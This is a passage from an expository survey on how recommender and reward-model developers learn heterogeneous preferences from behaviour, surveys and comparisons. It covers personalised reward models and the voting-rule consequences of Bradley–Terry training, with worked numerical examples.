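In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 4,965 American users spent about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on wellbeing. It also influenced whom they followed, as 11.7% of those who switched followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The analysis suggests that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm after they turn it off. Following an account seems more deliberate than clicking, but it too depends partly on what the algorithm has shown. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their chronological baseline, which consisted of tweets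 from followed accounts.

### Feeds built from what users ask for

Another approach is to let people describe the feed they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared two ways of doing this. When the feed was based on an interview about participants' wishes, 48% preferred it to the baseline feed, 29% preferred the baseline, and the rest had no preference. When participants specified a feed manually, 33% preferred their own feed and 28% preferred the baseline. Many people seem to need help putting their wishes into a form that a ranking system can use.

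Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. The participants put together feeds for an imaginary person that were higher in quality than one that maximized engagement, and they found these feeds more satisfying. The study can't show how common the gap is, because the team excluded four people who didn't have one. People may also choose worthier material for someone else than for themselves.

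An algorithm that has good information about preferences can use it. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) elicited people's preferences and then gave them recommendations. When the algorithm optimized only for the user's benefit, people chose options with a higher expected value.

### Do recommenders have a coherent justification?

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, object to the usual justification for recommenders, which is that they estimate people's preferences and use them to recommend good items. They point out that this justification is a moral one, because it treats satisfying people's preferences as the measure of how well off they are. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.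 They therefore question whether recommenders have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

The justification assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences and that satisfying those preferences makes them better off. The Twitter results cast doubt on the first assumption, at least for politics. Using surveys instead of clicks might fix that problem, but it wouldn't support the second assumption, because someone may sincerely want to read attacks on their political opponents and be no better off for reading them.

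A platform could avoid the objection by dropping any claim about welfare and saying only that it gives people what they choose, as a shop does. It would then have to stop describing a more engaging feed as better for its users. A more ambitious defence is that using an imperfect measure can still do people good, and that developers can't wait for philosophers to agree on a theory of welfare. That seems right, but developers still need some idea of what the measure stands for to notice when it fails. Milli and colleagues found the problem with political tweets only because they had asked people about something they could not learn from engagement data.

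The objection matters for aggregation because a voting rule works with whatever comparisons it receives. A majority vote based on viewing time picks the item that most people watch for longer. However fair the rule is, the result is a collective preference only if the viewing times reflect individual preferences.

### The case for behavioural data

Behavioural data are plentiful. In six months, Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions. Their three surveys drew about 26,000 responses, falling from 16,823 in the first round to 3,739 in the last. Behaviour is also up to date, since a new interest can show up in someone's viewing the same evening. It can also be harder to fake than a stated preference, because watching a documentary takes an hour.

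That last argument holds better for viewing time than for clicks and likes, which take almost no effort. Publishers can exploit engagement data too. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running many of its most popular pages for American ethnic and religious groups. They mainly reposted material that had already attracted a lot of engagement.

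Behavioural data, despite their volume, may be more selective than survey data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, whereas a platform can survey a random sample of users about a random sample of posts. Defenders of behavioural data object that only some people answer surveys, so the developer still has to check whether those who ignore the survey differ from those who answer.

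### Surveys, controls and combined scores

At the workshop, five of seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual posts, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Users can't answer for every post, so platforms train a model to predict their answers. On one platform, the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

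Survey answers also depend on the question. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" produce different rankings, and a company can try wordings until one supports a change it already wants to make. Like the paid annotators who contradicted themselves, survey respondents may answer differently on another day.

Controls, such as "see less like this" or blocking an account, let people state a preference whenever they have one, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use controls other than the follow button. Only 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default, so the setting reflected the default at least as much as anyone's preference. Some people also report or block posts strategically, to bury them for everyone else. But when people do use controls, the information is valuable. Facebook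 trained a model to predict when users would dismiss a post and included it in the ranking, and "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%.

A combined score adds several signals together, each with its own weight. In the gossip example, suppose the user would call 90% of the lessons worth their time, but only 30% of the gossip clips. If the score is

predicted minutes + w × predicted chance of "worth my time"

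then lessons score 8 + 0.9w and gossip scores 20 + 0.3w. Lessons come first only if w is above 20, so a certain "yes" has to count for more than 20 minutes of viewing. If the survey model is weak and predicts 65% and 55% instead, w has to be above 120. A developer who adds a survey signal with a modest weight may therefore change almost nothing.

The weight expresses how much attention a considered "yes" is worth, and platforms cannot determine that from viewing data alone. They often look for the weights that maximize retention, which again makes behaviour the final measure of preference. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) pairs a module that maximizes engagement with one that discourages long sessions. In simulations, many users of the first version eventually left altogether. Updating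 both modules after every interaction made balanced use more stable, but the team has not tested this on real people.

For most developers, the best starting point is probably to survey randomly chosen users about randomly chosen items and use behaviour to predict their answers. A long viewing time then raises an item's score only to the extent that it predicts a "yes". Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, which optimizes for passive engagement only where it is consistent with stated preferences. The developer should test the predictions separately on political content, where engagement is most likely to mislead. Controls should mainly change the feed of the person who uses them, because giving them much weight in other people's rankings encourages organized groups to abuse them.

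## Represent users who want different things

After deciding which answers and behaviour to trust, the developer has to decide how much information to keep about the people they came from. They can fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons, one to each group of users, or one to each person. More specific models need more answers from each person and more information about them, but a shared model makes the same prediction for people who disagree.

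### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Two students type the same question, so the reward model receives the same input for both. One comes from a low-income family and needs to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid, while the other would rather read about something else. If 80% of users prefer the other answer and say so, a Bradley–Terry model scores the answer about grants 1.4 points lower for both students.

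The hidden context here is family income. In other cases it could be the instructions a labeller received, the day of the week or a random lapse of attention, so the term covers response instability as well as firm disagreement. A developer could add income to the model's input, but would first have to know that it matters and persuade people to reveal it. Even then, students with equal incomes would differ in other ways.

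The main options have different requirements. The figures for personal models come from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Data and privacy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | One answer per person is enough, without names | Treats all users alike |
| One model per group | Group labels, or enough linked answers to infer the groups | Treats members of a group alike |
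| Shared functions with personal weights | Linked answers from many people, then 10 to 20 from each newcomer | Misses tastes that the shared functions don't cover |
| A separate model per person | Typically thousands of answers from each person | Few people will answer that many questions |

Halpern and colleagues report that developers building group models typically cluster people by demographics or by patterns in their answers. They also describe an alternative that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the proportions in the data, without assigning anyone to a group. For example, a 73–27 split might become two models with weights of 73% and 27%, which would preserve the split but not explain it.

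### Learning a spread of scores

A developer who doesn't know what the hidden context is can still estimate how much it matters. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a spread of possible scores instead of one score. In the simpler of its two versions, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

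where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. The training penalty is the same as in ordinary reward modelling.

The model can estimate σ because whether a controversial answer wins a comparison depends mostly on who is judging and hardly on the quality of the competitor. Suppose answer A has a mean of 0 and is compared with a weak competitor with a mean of −1 and a strong one with a mean of 1, both with standard deviations of 0.5. If A's standard deviation is also 0.5, it beats the weak one 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3, it beats them 63% and 37% of the time.

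Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the effect of hidden context across a dataset with

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average σ²)

which is the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves explain. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which labellers had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Models trained on one half at a time had an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. On the mixed data it fell to 0.53, although nobody had told the model that there were two sets of instructions.

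The spread of scores can also make a reward model more cautious. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The second version of distributional preference learning, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, did so 32% of the time when used in the ordinary way. Ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their score distributions lowered the rate to 13% by steering the model away from disputed answers. Its accuracy on helpfulness was then 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

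A wide spread shows that an answer is controversial, but not who wants it. It may not even reflect lasting disagreement, because labellers who judge an answer at random also widen its spread.

### Shared functions and personal weights

To give people different answers, a developer has to link each person's comparisons together. Low-rank reward modelling needs relatively few comparisons because it assumes that people differ along a small number of dimensions.

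It represents these dimensions with basis functions, written V. Each one takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and in practice a single neural network computes them all. Each person has a weight vector w, which contains one weight per basis function, and their personal reward for an answer is

wV = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

This resembles how recommender systems multiply a user's numbers by an item's numbers. But the network computes V from the text, so it can score an answer nobody has seen before.

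Suppose there are two basis functions, one for brevity and one for warmth, and a user writes that they failed their driving test. Ana's weights are (1, 0.2) and Ben's are (0.2, 1).

| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Ana's reward | Ben's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a short list of things to practise | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| B: some sympathy, then the list | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| C: a long, comforting letter | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

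Ana ranks the answers A, B, C, and Ben ranks them C, B, A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ana would choose A over B about 65% of the time and A over C about 92% of the time. A model that used the average of their weights, (0.6, 0.6), would rank B first for both, although it is neither person's favourite.

In a real system, nobody specifies features such as brevity and warmth in advance. Training fits V and everyone's weights jointly, using comparisons that record who made them and the usual Bradley–Terry loss applied to each person's own reward wV. If some people keep choosing short answers and others long ones, a basis function that tracks length lets the model predict both groups' choices, with different weights for each.

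The result isn't unique, because doubling V and halving every w leaves all the rewards unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training was unstable unless they started from a standard decomposition of the table of choices and penalized large weights. Basis functions can also blend into one another, so they may not correspond to anything a person would recognize. Freedman notes that one existing method, LoRe, allows only non-negative weights. The jury method also allows negative weights, so that one person can dislike what another likes.

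For a new user, the developer keeps V fixed and fits only w, by logistic regression. Suppose Chloe chooses A over C. A scores 3 higher on brevity and 3 lower on warmth, so she probably gives brevity more weight. If she then chooses B over A, she probably gives brevity less than twice the weight of warmth. These two choices narrow down her weights considerably, but a real system needs more choices because people don't always answer consistently. The jury method also refits weights this way as values change.

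### How many comparisons are enough

Shenfeld and colleagues found that about ten comparisons were enough to personalize a model's responses to a user, but they tested this on simulated users. A language model played 84 people, each with two traits, such as a liking for short responses. A judge, also a language model, preferred the personalized responses to ordinary ones 77% of the time after five comparisons, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. Fitting a separate reward model to each user took about 25 times as much data to perform as well. Fifteen comparisons chosen to reveal the most about a user's weights worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

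They then tried the method on 28 human volunteers, using the basis functions learned from the simulated users. After 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalized answers to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because neither V nor the original model had been fitted to these people. But the sample was small, and the simulated traits included stylistic ones such as length and formality, so the result may not hold for moral or political disagreements.

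### What one answer per person cannot show

Many datasets contain a single answer from each person and no record of who gave it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out what such data can establish about one question. They describe a population with three quantities:

- μ is the share of people who choose A minus the share who choose B.
- α is the share of responses that would be "no preference" if the form allowed it.
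- τ is lasting disagreement, measured as the variance between people's average answers, with A counted as 1, B as −1 and no preference as 0.

If people without a preference choose at random, anonymous forced choices reveal μ exactly but only set limits on the other two:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

In the earlier example, 73 of 100 people chose A, so μ is 0.46 and the share without a preference could be anything from 0 to 54%. At 54%, 46 people prefer A and the other 54 toss a coin, which also gives A 73 votes on average. Lasting disagreement could be anything from 0 to 0.79. If the vote is 50–50, everyone may be indifferent, or half may firmly want A and half firmly want B.

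A "no preference" button reveals α, and repeating questions reveals τ:

τ = 2 × (how often two people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

In the example, two people chosen at random disagree 39% of the time. If people contradict themselves on 18% of repeats, τ is 0.43, a little over half its maximum. Saravanan and colleagues propose asking more questions or abstaining when α is high, personalizing when τ is high, and averaging the answers when both are low. The formula for τ assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their stable views, so the estimate is too high when people remember their first answer and repeat it.

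The tests of all this were synthetic, and measuring τ for individual questions takes a lot of data. If the true values are at least 0.1 from the developer's cut-offs, the paper guarantees a 95% chance of choosing the right response with about 15,000 pairs of repeated answers to one question. This bound is cautious, and a few dozen pairs were enough in the simulations. Still, most developers will have to estimate τ for types of question rather than for each one.

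### Two comparisons, or a choice of three

A developer can also learn how preferences vary across the population by asking each person for two comparisons. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that one comparison per person reveals only the average weight vector, while two reveal the entire distribution of weights.

Imagine two towns. In the first, half the residents like short, cool answers and half like long, warm ones. In the second, half like short, warm answers and half like long, cool ones. If a surveyor asks each resident only one question, every vote will be 50–50 in both towns, because each resident has an exact opposite. If the surveyor instead asks everyone about both length and warmth, the people who choose the short answer will also choose the cool one in the first town and the warm one in the second.

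The difference matters if the developer is considering a short, cool answer. Its average value is zero in both towns. In the first town, half the residents love it and half hate it, but in the second, everyone is indifferent because what they like about it cancels out what they dislike.

The proof's main assumptions are that people's rewards are weighted sums of known features, that everyone has the same overall strength of preference, and that the developer can produce a pair of answers that differ in any chosen direction. If the developer can also control how large the difference is, it is enough to ask each person one graded question, such as whether they strongly prefer answer A.

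These conditions explain why Ge and colleagues can recover average utility from single comparisons, even though Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this is impossible in general. (*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the same negative point about training a language model directly on anonymous comparisons.) If everyone has the same total strength of preference, a student who cares a lot about grants must care less about other things, and answers to questions that trade off the two will show this. But if low-income students care more about everything, their choices will look the same as if they cared less, and the method will underestimate what they stand to gain.

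Asking people for the best of three answers also reveals which preferences go together. Suppose answers A and B are short, C is long, and each wins 50% of its comparisons with each of the others. If people who like A also tend to like B, those two will split the votes of people who want a short answer. In an extreme case, C gets 50% of the first choices and A and B get 25% each. If tastes for the three are unrelated and equally variable, each gets a third. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise data can't distinguish these cases but best-of-three choices can, provided that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution.

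Collecting two comparisons from each person also preserves more privacy than building a personal model. The developer can store both answers in one record and then discard the person's identity, whereas a personal model requires a lasting profile of what someone likes.

### What response times add

A developer who can't link answers at all may still be able to record how long each one took. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, b, on one side or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which is the difference in utility. The chance of choosing A is

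1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

so the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and strong preferences produce fast answers.

In the student example with b = 1, suppose the 80% who don't need a grant have a drift of −0.5 (a slight preference against the answer about grants), and the other 20%, the low-income students, have a drift of 3. The answer about grants wins only 41% of the choices, although the average drift is +0.2 in its favour. However, the low-income students decide in a little over a third of the others' time. Echenique and colleagues derive a formula that converts each response time into a weight, so that the weighted average of the choices recovers the average drift. The formula requires only one anonymous answer per person. They also show how to estimate b from the response times if it is unknown.

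The formula recovers the population's average preference, not each person's. It also assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a careful person who always answers slowly would look nearly indifferent. The basic version also treats the whole response time as deciding time. Both problems could be serious for chatbots, where two long answers may take minutes to read, though an appendix discusses adjustments for them. The paper's real data come from choices between rewards at different times. In tests on those data and in simulations, the method did about as well as one that was given the threshold, while a method that used only the choices remained biased however much data it had. Standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times, though they would be very easy to record.

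### Learning from an anonymous crowd

*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) combines anonymous data with personal weights. People compared recordings of simulated robots and vehicles moving. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and for every comparison, the method subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the preferred recording's. It then applies principal component analysis to these differences to find the directions in which they vary most, and uses those directions as the basis. A new user answers some questions, and the method gives more weight to the directions that predict their choices well.

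This is compatible with the limits on anonymous data. The crowd's answers only need to show the directions in which preferences vary, and the newcomer's own answers, which are linked to each other, show how that person combines them.

In a task where a robot arm could reach for one of four goals, the method predicted 94% of simulated users' choices, compared with 55% for a single reward model. It did almost as well on users whose goals were absent from the training data, with 94% on the reaching task and 78% on a driving task after 30 answers. But in the hardest task, a kitchen with four possible jobs, it predicted 72% of choices and the resulting robot did the job the user wanted in only about 5% of runs. A version of the method that was given annotators' identities predicted 78% of choices, and its robot succeeded in 66% of runs. A reward model can rank existing recordings fairly well and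 still be a poor guide for learning new behaviour, so a developer who doesn't use identities should test the finished system as well as the predictions. The simulated users were also easier to tell apart than real people, because each wanted only one thing.

### Where personal models fail

Personal models are unreliable for people with short histories. In simulations by Shenfeld and colleagues, a personal reward model needed about five answers from a newcomer to predict their choices better than a pooled model did. Their penalty on large weights also pulls a newcomer's weights towards zero, where the model treats all responses as equally good. It seems better to start newcomers at the population's average weights and adjust from there as they give more answers.

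Sparse data can also spoil the basis functions. Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't use PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings from people in 75 countries, in its original form because different people had rated different conversations. If Ana and Ben never judge the same pair of answers, it is hard to tell whether their ratings differ because of their tastes or because they saw different answers. The team used language models to fill in the missing judgments, so their PRISM results partly reflect simulated people too. Developers who want to fit such a model should have many people answer the same set of questions.

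Collecting more answers from a newcomer won't help if she cares about something that V leaves out. Suppose Dana wants advice that mentions public transport, but the basis functions measure only brevity and warmth. Two responses that differ only in what they say about public transport get the same score under every possible w. The repeat-question test can reveal this problem. If Dana gives the same answer to 82% of repeated questions, a good model should predict at least 82% of her choices. If the model's accuracy stays at 65% after 30 answers, the developer probably needs a new basis function, and until then should rely on the pooled model or ask Dana directly what she wants.

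Even an accurate personal model can be harmful if it shows people only what they already agree with, and Halpern and colleagues note calls to limit personalization for this reason. A personal model also can't settle decisions that people have to share. If Ana and Ben each use a private chatbot, she can get the list and he can get the letter. But if a driving school wants to publish one answer on its website, it can learn from Ana's and Ben's weights only that she ranks the options A, B, C and he ranks them C, B, A, and someone still has to choose a rule for combining the rankings. The same problem arises when a platform sets one moderation policy for everyone or a hospital decides who receives a kidney.

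## Choose a voting rule

The driving school can't settle its question by counting votes, because Ana and Ben rank the answers in opposite orders, so every pair ties. Their personal rewards also measure how strongly they feel, and the rewards add up to 4.8 for B and 3.6 for each of the others. With more people, exact ties become rare, but the developer still has to decide whether a strong preference counts for more than a weak one, and whether to choose the answer a majority prefers or one that nearly everyone finds acceptable.

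### Why Bradley–Terry training ranks by Borda score

A developer who fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's comparisons has in effect chosen the Borda rule. If the developer has unlimited comparisons and the model can give each answer any score, the model ranks the answers in exactly the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, whose central equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

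Write P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z, and r for the scores. Training looks for the scores with the lowest average penalty. At that lowest point, a tiny change in the score of any one answer y makes no difference to the penalty. Differentiating the penalty shows that this happens when

average over z of P(y, z) = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The left side is y's Borda score. (Both averages count y as tying with itself, which doesn't change the order if all answers appear equally often.) The right side is the win rate the model predicts for y. It depends on y only through r(y), and it rises whenever r(y) rises. So an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

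This can go against a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours, where 60% rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

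B wins, though 60% of people prefer A to B. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores B 0.31 above A and C 1.24 below A. It therefore predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% would.

If the developer removes C and fits the model again, A wins by 60% to 40%. Nobody has changed their mind about A or B, and everybody thinks C is worse than B, yet the winner depends on whether C is in the dataset.

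A is the Condorcet winner here, because a majority prefers it to each other answer. If a few people change their minds, so that 49% rank the answers A, B, C and 51% rank them B, C, A, the Condorcet winner switches from A to B. The Borda scores become 0.49 for A, 0.755 for B and 0.255 for C, so B still wins under Borda. But Borda isn't more stable in general. In this example, the Borda winner changes when support for A crosses two-thirds instead of one half, and near that point a small amount of response instability or preference drift can change the winner just as easily.

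A routine step in preparing the data can also change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers and train only on which answer won, discarding the size of the majority. The reward model then ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the 60–40 example, A wins two votes, B one and C none, so this step alone changes the winner from B to A.

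### Majority or compromise

Whether A or B is the better choice depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which rankings don't show. Suppose the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The 60% value A at 1 and C at 0, but they may like B nearly as much as A or hardly at all.

| Answer | Average utility if the 60% value B at 0.9 | Average utility if the 60% value B at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
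| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The rankings are identical in both columns, so majority rule chooses A both times and Borda chooses B both times. Each rule chooses the answer with the highest average utility in only one column.

The case for Borda is that it favours answers that do well against many alternatives and ranks polarizing answers lower. A chatbot that gives everybody the same reply should often avoid answers that 40% of people rank last. Critics object that Borda favours bland answers with broad, moderate approval over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A developer who wants good jokes or poems should take this objection seriously.

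Borda also uses the gaps between ranks as a rough clue to how strongly people prefer one answer to another. The 40% place C between B and A, while the 60% place A and B next to each other, so the Borda score treats the 40% as caring more about the choice between A and B. This clue is somewhat useful if the answers are spread fairly evenly over the range of quality, but it is of very little use if C is just a clumsier version of B.

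### Near-duplicate answers

Language models produce many near-duplicate answers. A developer who samples ten answers to a prompt may get seven paraphrases of one idea and three of another, and that split reflects how the model generates text rather than what people prefer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that, under standard RLHF, adding an answer almost identical to an existing one can substantially change the rewards of the other answers.

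Suppose 70% of people rank the answers A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores are 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.15 for C, so A wins. Then someone adds a paraphrase of C, and people split evenly between the two versions. A still beats each competitor 70% of the time, so its score stays at 0.70. B now always beats two competitors, so its score rises to (0.3 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.77, and B wins. With ten versions of C in the dataset, A would need the support of nearly 92% of people to win. Anyone who can add answers to the dataset could manipulate the result this way, and paraphrases can also change it by accident.

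Procaccia and colleagues represent each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together, and give less weight to answers in crowded regions. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If A, B and C originally had a third of the space each, C and its paraphrase now get a sixth each, and A wins again. Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators. Near-duplicates changed the standard reward model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's.

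The quality of the correction depends on the quality of the similarity measure. Many text representations can place two answers close together when they differ only by the word "not", even though their meanings are opposite. The developer therefore has to check the measure on the topics where people disagree.

The same sensitivity affects public rankings of language models. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that its ranking depends on which models are paired with each other, and that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

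### Cycles and maximal lotteries

One difficulty with majority rule is that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose 40% of people rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, so whichever answer the developer chooses, a majority would prefer another one.

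Under Borda, B scores 0.55, A 0.525 and C 0.425, so B wins even though 65% of people prefer A to B. In a symmetrical cycle, all the Borda scores are equal. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that random variation in training would then push the model towards one option for no good reason.

A maximal lottery avoids an arbitrary choice by giving each answer a probability. To define it, imagine a game in which two players each name an answer. The first player receives the majority margin of their answer over the other player's, and the second player loses the same amount. The margins here are 0.30 for A over B, 0.50 for B over C and 0.20 for C over A. Each player may choose at random with whatever probabilities they like. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p that never loses on average:

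sum over y of p(y) × M(y, z) ≥ 0 for every answer z

where M(y, z) is the margin of y over z. The game is the same for both players, so neither can guarantee a gain, and a theorem of John von Neumann guarantees that a strategy which never loses exists.

In a three-way cycle, the solution makes all three averages zero:

against A: −0.30 p(B) + 0.20 p(C) = 0

against B: 0.30 p(A) − 0.50 p(C) = 0

against C: −0.20 p(A) + 0.50 p(B) = 0

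The equation for A gives p(C) = 1.5 p(B), and the equation for C gives p(A) = 2.5 p(B). Since the probabilities add up to 1, A gets 50%, B gets 20% and C gets 30%. Against A, the lottery produces B 20% of the time and loses by 0.30, and produces C 30% of the time and wins by 0.20, so its average margin is −0.06 + 0.06 = 0. The average is also zero against B (0.15 − 0.15) and against C (−0.10 + 0.10).

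For larger sets of answers, a computer can find the lottery quickly with linear programming. Later work showed that an urn process can also approximate the lottery from repeated pairwise votes.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. In the 60–40 example, everybody gets A every time. The lottery randomizes only where majorities conflict, so it does not provide proportional representation. Someone in a stable minority of 40%, or even 49%, may never see the answer they prefer.

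Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for maximal lotteries partly because they limit the effect of irrelevant options. If the lottery gives an answer no probability, removing that answer changes nothing, so C can't determine whether A or B wins, as it does under Borda. Adding an exact duplicate of an answer also leaves the other answers' probabilities unchanged. If the developer adds a copy of B to the cycle, A and C keep their 50% and 30%, and the two copies share the other 20%. But a near-duplicate can greatly change the probability of the answer it resembles. If even a tiny majority prefers the near-duplicate to B, it gets the whole 20% and B gets nothing.

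The probabilities can also change in strange ways when opinions change. Suppose that 5% of people in the cycle switch from A, B, C to A, C, B. B's margin over C falls from 0.50 to 0.40, but B's probability goes up, because the lottery becomes 44% A, 22% B and 33% C. A's probability falls because A had benefited from B's large margin over C, the answer that beats A. A developer would have trouble explaining this to the people who voted.

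Random answers are also unacceptable in some uses. A platform can't fairly remove one person's post and leave up an identical one because of a random draw. It could draw once and apply the result to everybody, or choose the answer whose worst defeat is smallest. In the cycle, that answer is A, which loses only to C, by 60% to 40%. Variety is harmless when a chatbot suggests films or names for a pet, and people may prefer it.

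### When a reward model overrules everybody

Bradley–Terry training always respects a unanimous preference if it can set each answer's score freely. Real reward models can't set scores freely, because they compute every score from the same parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model can then rank one answer above another even if everyone prefers the second. They study models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network.

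Suppose the features are length and warmth. Among the people surveyed, 75% like both equally, and 25% dislike length and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Length | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The 75% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 25% rank them C, B, A. Every comparison therefore splits 75–25, and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly, about 0.76 apart. A and B differ only by one unit of length, so a unit of length must add 0.76 to the score. B has one more unit of both length and warmth than C and also scores 0.76 higher, so warmth must add nothing.

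Suppose we now add a slightly shorter copy of each answer, and make the copy of C warmer by twice as much as we shorten it. Everybody prefers this copy to C. The 75% prefer it because the extra warmth outweighs the lost length, and the 25% because it is shorter. If the changes are small enough, they hardly affect the fit, so the model still gives longer answers higher scores and warmth almost no weight, and it scores the copy below C.

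The result holds for a broad family of training penalties, including the Bradley–Terry one. The published construction contains an incorrect value, but Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the error is easy to correct and that the theorem still holds.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure as competition between comparisons for influence over a limited set of weights. When people disagree about a pair of answers, a large gap between the two scores raises the penalty whichever answer is ahead, so disagreement limits how large the weights can get. Within that limit, training favors the comparisons that reduce the penalty most, which are usually those between very different answers or those that point in common directions. A unanimous preference about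 a small, unusual difference may be outweighed.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a more flexible model can still violate unanimity, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a simple neural network of any fixed width of at least two. But they prove that training a linear model respects unanimity if the differences between compared options are equally large and cover every direction evenly. This suggests choosing or reweighting comparisons so that rare differences have enough influence. Even with balanced data, the model can contradict a complete ranking that majorities agree on.

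Ge and colleagues instead change the rule. Their method fills the ranking one place at a time. Each place goes to the answer with the most head-to-head wins among those that some set of weights could put there without violating a unanimous preference. The method imposes unanimity as a separate condition because, as they also prove, no linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority vote can guarantee it. The method works if, for each person, some weighting of the features can produce that person's own ranking.

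Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They let individual scores deviate from the weighted sum and minimize the total deviation. A developer can't use these deviations for answers outside the dataset, so the method also tries to reduce the errors the weighted sum makes without them. On a dataset of real people's preferences, the resulting linear model violated unanimous or majority preferences 16% less often than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

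These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in large reward models, whose features usually change during training. Complete agreement is also rare when there are many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A model is clearly defective if it ranks one answer above another that is better on all three, and a developer can test for this with pairs of answers where one is slightly better on every principle.

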